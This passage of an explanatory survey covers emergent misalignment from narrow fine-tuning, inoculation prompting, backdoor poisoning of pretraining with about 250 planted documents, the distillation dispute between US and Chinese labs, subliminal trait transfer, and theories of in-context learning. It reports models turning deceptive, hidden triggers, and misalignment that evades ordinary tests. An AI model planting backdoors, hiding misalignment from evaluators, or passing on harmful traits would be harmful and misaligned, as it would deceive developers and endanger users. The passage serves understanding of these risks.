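Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of a model's earlier safety training. Erosion does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in models without that training. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a Qwen base model, though they urge caution about the rates because the model answered everything in code, which made it hard to distinguish bad code from bad intentions. Erosion may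 still be part of the cause, since the fine-tuning weakens the assistant feature, which post-training had strengthened.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) examines why training doesn't teach the model only to write bad code. It reports that a model can learn this narrow solution if training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, training favors the general solution because it reaches a lower loss and withstands small disturbances better. This is compatible with the character explanation and fills a gap in it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the similarity of a base model's internal representations to question whether the spread beyond code is surprising, since bad code and bad advice may have similar representations in a model even if they look unrelated to a person.

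### Weaker replications and newer models

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with risky financial advice and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, but found it brittle. They trained the model on bad advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of bad advice did little. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They also found no consistent link between the behaviour and the sudden internal shift that earlier researchers had reported.

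The broadest test so far dates from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

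so a model that goes from 10 to 40 per cent bad answers has a shift of 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. The table gives averages over the datasets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Ability tests | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
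| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The two newest models changed least, but that doesn't establish that newer models resist bad data. The researchers trained small sets of extra weights attached to each model. In Qwen3.8, these reached the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, in only 16 of 64 layers, so the method may have had less effect on that model. Gemma 4 looks safe on average but still shifted a lot on deception. Ministral 3 also lost some general ability, so a few of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

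When these models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset from the first experiments, they averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but the wider test still found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The high rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are therefore a poor guide to how the same dataset affects other models, and a score of 0.00 on the eight questions doesn't show that the dataset had no effect.

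### Repairing the data or changing the request

Wang and colleagues nearly undid the damage to GPT-4o with more fine-tuning. After 120 examples of secure code, only one answer, an ambiguous one, still counted as misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice left a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent, even though the original problem came from code. Given what Rao and colleagues found about answer length, a developer should check such a repair on several models before relying on it.

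Mixing in enough good examples can also prevent misalignment, at least on ordinary tests. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, only when three-quarters of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, which could give developers an early warning.

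Dubiński and colleagues found that both remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent good conversations. The resulting model did well on the ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. Corrective training worked better, but after 10,000 good conversations the rate under the Python prompt was 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without it.

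Developers can also keep the bad answers and change the prompts, as in the class control. In a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it when they tested the model. Misalignment fell sharply for insecure code and two other datasets. The prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour, since a similar one that only mentioned writing code didn't help. The model still learned to write insecure code, so the method only limits how far the effects of the bad data spread.

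The training prompt can become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 in the same way and then gave it harmless system prompts, including one that asked it to be "maximally truth-seeking". Some of these prompts brought back misaligned answers, though they did not do so in the original model. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem. After they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, the exact training prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6 per cent if a Qwen model had.

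Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic's own study of the method reports that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the protection. The technique still seems worth using because it lowers the overall rate of misalignment, but developers need to test with prompts that resemble the training data.

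### About 250 planted documents

In all these experiments, bad examples make up a large part of the fine-tuning data. A few hundred planted documents can also change a model's behaviour when they are a tiny part of its pretraining data. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents.

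| Model size | Planted documents that worked | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 250 | 0.00016% |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. When Souly and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning data, they again found that the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

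That differs from the dilution results, where the share mattered a great deal, because the two kinds of data teach different things. A backdoor is a narrow rule tied to a rare cue. Clean documents contain almost no information about what should follow that cue, so adding more of them doesn't counteract the rule. Emergent misalignment changes answers to ordinary questions, so every good conversation in the mixture counteracts it. The conditional misalignment that survives dilution is more like an unintended backdoor.

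Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. A more harmful behaviour might need more documents. The study also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would first have to get through cleaning and quality filters like those of the K2-Horizon team. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant for a flagship model.

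### Who can write into a training set

Fine-tuning services give customers the most direct access to a model's training. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o without having its weights because OpenAI trains the model on files that customers upload. A service can screen those files for obviously harmful text, but plausible code with a subtle flaw or slightly wrong advice may pass. The damage may also appear in subjects the file doesn't cover, so checking the finished model matters at least as much as checking the file.

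Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but nobody outside the developer can be sure that it will reach a training corpus. Souly and colleagues say an attacker could also go through the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that there has been much less research on whether this is feasible.

Suppose the pump firm buys 6,000 repair answers, many of which skip a safety step because the supplier's staff cut corners. The firm uploads them to a fine-tuning service, and the resulting assistant gives a customer dangerous advice about medicine. The supplier wrote nothing about medicine, the firm never tested the assistant on medical questions, and the service trained the model as the firm had asked. Contracts can divide the cost among these three, but the injured customer is not a party to those contracts.

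The experiments indicate who could have prevented the harm, though they can't settle who should be liable. The firm can best check its repair answers because it employs people who know pumps. The service can better test for broad changes because it has the original model for comparison and can inspect features the firm can't see, such as the toxic persona. The firm also has a weak excuse if it knows that such changes happen and releases the assistant without testing it.

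Planted web pages are a harder case. The person who wrote them is the most to blame but probably the hardest to find. Ordinary tests won't include the trigger, so the developer may not learn of the backdoor until somebody uses it. Even then, tracing it to a page requires a record of where each document came from, such as the web addresses in TxT360. Only the developer can search a closed corpus, and it may have little reason to publish what it finds.

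## Distillation: training on another company's model outputs

Other developers' models generated most of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Researchers call this distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. It is a routine way to make a small, cheap model that does some things nearly as well as a large one. Companies regularly distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's is disputed.

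### From a teacher's answers to a student

The developer chooses prompts that cover the skill it wants to copy. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if available. It then discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest, after which the student works without the teacher.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

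A student model learns more from a teacher's reasoning than from bare answers because the reasoning gives it a target at every intermediate step. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. This student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored 47.0 per cent.

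### Training on text or on probabilities

A student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "If the pump leaks, replace the" and only four tokens are plausible. The student starts by giving each of them 0.25. Training changes each token's score in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

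| Next token | Teacher's probability | Push if the teacher wrote "seal" | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| seal | 0.60 | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| gasket | 0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| hose | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| motor | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

With text alone, the target is 1 for "seal" and 0 for everything else, so training pushes "gasket" down as hard as "motor", even though the teacher gave "gasket" 30 per cent. Over hundreds of sampled answers, the pushes would average out to those in the last column. The full probabilities provide the same information at once.

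A student model can use a teacher's probabilities to learn something its training examples leave out. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to recognise handwritten digits this way, without showing it a single 3. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

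A developer with the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities. Customers of a closed service mostly get only text, so the dispute between American and Chinese companies is largely about text, especially reasoning.

### From DeepSeek to the September advisory

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later gave an account that is compatible with this claim. It wrote in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into the pretraining data of R1's base model, but that the web pages it had crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

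In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In an April memo, the White House also alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns.

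On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), and allege that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Two days later Anthropic published new figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares them with the company's February figures.

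| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

The exchange counts don't measure how many training examples the laboratories got from Claude. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their training systems. But the counts leave out transcripts that laboratories bought from resellers. Anthropic attributes the traffic using account records, internet addresses and similar evidence, most of which it hasn't published, so outsiders can't check the totals.

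In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some contained company code and working passwords. Forwarding could also distort tests of the Chinese models, because someone who tests Moonshot's model, Kimi, through its online service might be testing Claude. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights.

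### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also threatened countermeasures and accused the United States of double standards, since some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not answer the specific allegations and that, as far as is publicly known, the companies did not either.

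In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to research, distill, train and release a frontier model, as 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, which can take far less than two weeks. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's activity mentions only Opus models, so it doesn't settle whether Moonshot did this.

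Some of the advisory's details are odd. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. R1 also predates every Claude model on the list. DeepSeek released later versions of both models, which may explain some of this, but not why the list includes teachers released after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that doesn't forbid distillation. These slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but they don't refute its central charge.

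### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, some of whom credited its technical innovations.

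If an average exchange has 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain roughly 300 billion tokens. That is nearly as much as the K2-Horizon team used to fine-tune its flagship model, but only 2 per cent of what it used for pretraining. Distillation on this scale could therefore supply most of a model's post-training data, but it can't replace pretraining or the chips needed for it. DeepSeek's own experiment with R1 suggests how valuable distilled data can be.

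The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said in its V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. This shows that distillation could have produced much of the progress, but testing whether it did would require training the same student model with and without the disputed data, which only the Chinese companies could do.

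### Who owns an answer

US copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model writes without much human contribution probably has no copyright owner. If someone does own it, the owner is unlikely to be the AI company. OpenAI's terms, for example, give the user whatever rights exist in an answer. If the pump firm posts 500 chatbot-written repair answers on its website, a developer that copies them to train a model might not be infringing anyone's copyright.

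AI companies therefore rely on contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. A customer that breaks these terms can lose its account and might be sued, but distillation isn't in itself illegal. The terms also don't bind a developer that finds the answers on the pump firm's website, and courts might not enforce them fully. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later ruled in the Anthropic books case, dismissed a suit by X Corp against a company that had scraped public posts from X. He thought that enforcing X's terms would amount to a private copyright system over other people's posts. An AI company that uses its terms to control text nobody owns could meet the same objection.

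Trade secret law applies more readily to the teacher model's hidden reasoning than to its answers. A company can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer, but it can claim secrecy for reasoning it takes steps to conceal. US law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, so the alleged use of false accounts matters. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

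Access controls probably do more to prevent distillation than any of these laws. Anthropic checks the identity of suspicious customers, blocks requests that look like distillation, and has Claude return a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The US agencies also recommend making the answers given to suspected distillers subtly less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

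### The charge of inconsistency

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on millions of people's writing without asking, so critics question their right to object when others train on those models' outputs. This criticism has some force. If nobody owns the patterns that training extracts from a newspaper, as OpenAI argues in court, it is hard to see why OpenAI should own the patterns in GPT's answers.

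Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation but not to distillation in general. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports his objection that unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and perhaps charge less. The company also objects to the methods, including fake accounts and stolen payment cards, and to the loss of safeguards, since a student model doesn't inherit the teacher's protections against misuse.

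The complaint about fraud is the easiest to defend, because using a stolen card is wrong however the model's answers are used. But it applies only to how the outputs were obtained, not to training on them, and Anthropic's own record on obtaining data is poor. The company downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and Reddit sued it in 2025, alleging that it scraped users' posts in breach of the site's terms, which Anthropic disputes.

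*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* supports the complaint about competition, since direct competition counted against Ross. A student chatbot competes with its teacher more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. But authors also say that AI companies use their work to make cheaper substitutes for it. An AI company that dismisses their complaint as ordinary competition can't easily accuse Moonshot of theft for doing the same with its model's outputs.

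The real difference between distilling a model and training on books is safety, because distillation can spread dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, in a way that training on a romance novel does not. But this is an argument for controlling dangerous abilities, and it would apply equally to a Chinese model whose developers had never used Claude. AI companies can consistently complain of fraud and broken contracts, but they can't consistently call learning from someone else's published text theft when they trained their own models that way.

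### Teachers that permit it

Companies don't need to evade restrictions when a model's developer allows distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits people to train other models on its outputs, and DeepSeek released smaller models distilled from R1 and based on Qwen and Llama. The K2-Horizon team generated trillions of tokens by running GPT-OSS and Qwen3 on its own computers, where no provider could cut off its access. Such permission also weakens the commerce ministry's comparison, because an American company that distils an openly licensed Chinese model is allowed to do so. American companies rarely give this permission for their best models.

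A developer may have permission to train on a model's outputs even when that model's own training is disputed. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If the allegation is true, a developer who trains on text from one of those models is also distilling Claude indirectly, without having agreed to Anthropic's terms.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A student may also pick up a teacher's preference from text that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted number sequences and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Numbers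 from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained on that teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers didn't contain a coded message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to detect one. The preference also didn't appear when Cloud and colleagues put the sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them.

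The likely reason is that a model uses the same weights for many things. In a simplified example, a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its owl score, which measures its preference for owls, is 2a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1.4, so its number output rises from 2 to 2.4 and its owl score from 2 to 2.8. If a fresh copy of the original model is then trained to output 2.4 on number prompts, gradient training raises a and b equally, to 1.2 each, and the copy's owl score rises to 2.4. That is half the teacher's increase, though the copy's training data contained nothing about owls. In a model from a different base, other weights produce the numbers, and changing them has no particular connection with owls.

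Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. The proof doesn't show how much of a trait will pass on, and it covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

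Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. It has been found in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training small sets of extra weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results. Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA in a small network for recognising digits, though that network is far simpler than a chatbot.

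The result means that filtering model-written data by its content isn't enough when teacher and student share a base model. A filter can remove wrong answers, insults or every mention of owls, but the trait may lie in thousands of slight statistical tendencies, each harmless in itself. Developers often take this risk by distilling from an earlier version of the same model. They need to test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before collecting its outputs, then test the student on subjects the data doesn't cover. The risk is lower with a teacher from another model family, so Claude is unlikely to have passed hidden preferences to Qwen or Kimi this way, though they could still have learned habits visible in its text.

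## GPT-3 and after: learning from examples in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI showed that a model can get better at a task without any change to its weights if the prompt contains examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets. The model was given an instruction with no examples, one example, or as many examples as fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100.

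| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions, short factual questions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Translation from Romanian to English (BLEU score) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a person. Adding a single translated sentence to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's BLEU score for Romanian. GPT-3 couldn't have learned the language from one sentence, so it must have learned Romanian in pretraining, and the example mainly showed what kind of output to produce.

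Examples didn't always help. A single example lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, and examples made no clear difference on the Winograd test, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. But on WebQuestions, several examples brought GPT-3's score close to the 44.7 per cent that a smaller model achieved after being fine-tuned to answer such questions.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from pretraining. Much of the later research is about that question.

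### A rule in four examples

Suppose the pump firm sorts customers' messages with its own colour code, and a mechanic pastes four sorted messages into a prompt:

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| There is a puddle under the outlet | Red |
| The fuse blows when I switch it on | Blue |
| The motor hums but won't turn | Blue |
| The seal lets water through | Red |

The mechanic then adds "Water is dripping from the inlet hose" and leaves the label blank. Nothing in the pretraining data links leaks with red, so the model has to get the answer from the examples.

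The model turns every token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the final list at the blank to compute a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 0.78 for "Red". If the mechanic had swapped the colours in the examples, the same weights could have produced 0.78 for "Blue".

When the conversation ends, the software can discard these numbers, and the rule is then lost. If a new conversation opens with the hose message, nothing in the prompt makes Red a more likely answer. The text of the original prompt usually remains in the user's chat history and on the provider's servers, so the model can process the four examples again if the mechanic reopens the conversation.

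### Inferring the task

One explanation starts from what pretraining requires. To predict the next sentence of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt that gives Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. In their account, the examples indicate which familiar pattern is under way. They write this as

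p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

where a concept is a hidden property that shapes a whole document, such as its type. The formula averages the predictions that follow from every possible concept and gives more weight to concepts that fit the prompt.

For the colour code, suppose there are only three possible concepts. Under the firm's rule, leaks get Red and electrical faults get Blue 95 per cent of the time. The second concept reverses the colours, and in the third the labels are random. Before any examples, the concepts have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so Red and Blue are equally likely. The mechanic's four labels have a probability of 0.95⁴ = 0.815 under the firm's rule, almost zero under the reversed rule, and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if labels are random. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.0815 for the firm's rule and 0.05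 for random labels, so the firm's rule now has a probability of 0.62. The probability of Red for the dripping hose is then 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.78. After eight consistent examples, it would be 0.93.

Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor of this kind becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if the examples carry enough information to outweigh the prompt's unnatural transitions, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that few biographies would contain. They also trained small models on artificial documents, each based on a hidden concept. The models did better with more examples and with longer ones, and their ability to learn from the prompt depended on the hidden concepts being in the training data. In some settings, examples made the models perform worse, much as one example did for GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

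The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt is among those that generated the pretraining data. This assumption fits nationalities well, but it fits a newly invented colour code only if "sort messages by an arbitrary code" counts as one of those concepts.

### Heads that continue a pattern

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that let it learn from examples in the prompt. The attention mechanism consists of many units called heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence ABCAB, where the natural next token is C. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries a record that it followed B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token recorded as following B and raises the probability of C.

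In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads weakens in-context learning. These heads also appear abruptly during training, around when in-context learning improves sharply. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified two-layer model, the training time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

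An induction head can explain how a model repeats an unfamiliar part number from earlier in a prompt. The colour code needs a mechanism that doesn't rely on exact matches, because the dripping hose matches none of the earlier messages word for word. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit that might do this. Early layers gather evidence from different parts of the prompt, the model combines it into one list of numbers that represents the task, and later layers use that list to process the new input. These results come from small models, and larger ones may work differently.

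### A temporary learning algorithm

A model might also carry out something like training within its internal activity. Write each message as a number x, with 1 for a leak and −1 for an electrical fault, and each label as y, with 1 for Red and −1 for Blue. A tiny predictor multiplies x by a temporary weight w, which starts at 0. One step of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in ordinary training, changes it to

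w = η × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄)

where η sets the size of the step. Each of the four products is 1, so with η = 0.25 the new w is 1, and the prediction for a leak is 1 × 1 = 1, or Red. Swapping the colours would make w equal to −1.

The same prediction is also a sum of the example labels, each multiplied by how similar its message is to the new one. A simple attention head can compute this sum in a single pass. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and the small models they trained on numerical problems behaved in nearly the same way. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises other experiments in which such models also closely matched predictors trained by gradient descent.

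This is good evidence that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can contain a learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot uses one, because the test models were trained on little except sequences of solved problems. Reordering the examples also leaves the sum above unchanged, but it can noticeably change a language model's answers.

### How far the accounts agree

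The three accounts are partly compatible because they describe different things. Xie's formula gives the prediction a model should make, induction heads are parts of the model that might make it, and the learning-algorithm account describes the steps. For some problems with noisy numerical data, a standard learning algorithm called ridge regression gives exactly the Bayesian answer, so one computation can fit both the Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts.

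These explanations conflict when researchers treat any one as exact. Suppose a model gives the label Red a probability of 0.7 for the next message of some kind. If someone draws a label from that prediction and adds it to the prompt, the model's probability of Red will go up or down, but for a Bayesian predictor it must average 0.7 over the possible draws. *AutoElicit* cites tests in which language models broke this rule. *Distinct mechanisms* found four circuits that carry out different algorithms, so a single explanation probably won't cover every prompt.

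### Patterns in the corpus

A model can learn to follow examples in its prompt without being trained specifically to do so, but this ability depends on its pretraining data. It helps that ordinary text is bursty, meaning that a word like "impeller" is absent from most documents but might appear twenty times in one.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with images of handwritten characters. Some training sequences were bursty, meaning that the character to be labelled had already appeared several times with its label. Models trained on many such sequences learned to take the label from the sequence, even for characters that were not in their training data. Without bursts, models tended to store the labels in their weights. More kinds of characters and more variation within each kind also favoured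 in-context learning, presumably because both make labels harder to store. A mixture of a few common characters and many rare ones, similar to the mixture of words in a language, let a model both learn from the sequence and store labels in its weights.

Natural text gave a similar result. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same document that follow similar templates. Removing these parallel structures from the training text reduced in-context accuracy by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for removing random text. The pump firm's catalogue is full of such pairs, since it gives a name and a maximum pressure for each of thirty products, so it may help a model follow examples about subjects unrelated to pumps.

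The variety of tasks in a model's training data affects whether it can solve new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small models on numerical tasks. Models trained on few different tasks treated every new problem as if it were one of those tasks. Above a certain level of variety, the models solved new problems too, which they couldn't have done by exact Bayesian inference over their training tasks.

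### Random and reversed labels

Researchers can separate learning from recognition by giving a model examples with wrong labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell only slightly. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This suggests recognition, because a model that relied on how the examples matched texts to labels would have done much worse.

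Reversed labels can show whether a model would follow a consistent rule in the prompt, which random labels can't do because they contain no rule to learn. If a prompt marks every favourable film review "negative" and every hostile one "positive", a model that recognises the familiar task will label a new favourable review "positive", while a model that has learned the prompt's rule will label it "negative".

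Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while the largest often followed the reversed ones. Large models were also better with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which resemble the pump firm's colours. Post-training on instructions improved performance with meaningless labels but made models less likely to follow reversed ones. So both descriptions of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues considered can be true of language models, and how well each fits depends on the model and on whether the new rule contradicts an old one.

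### Hundreds of examples

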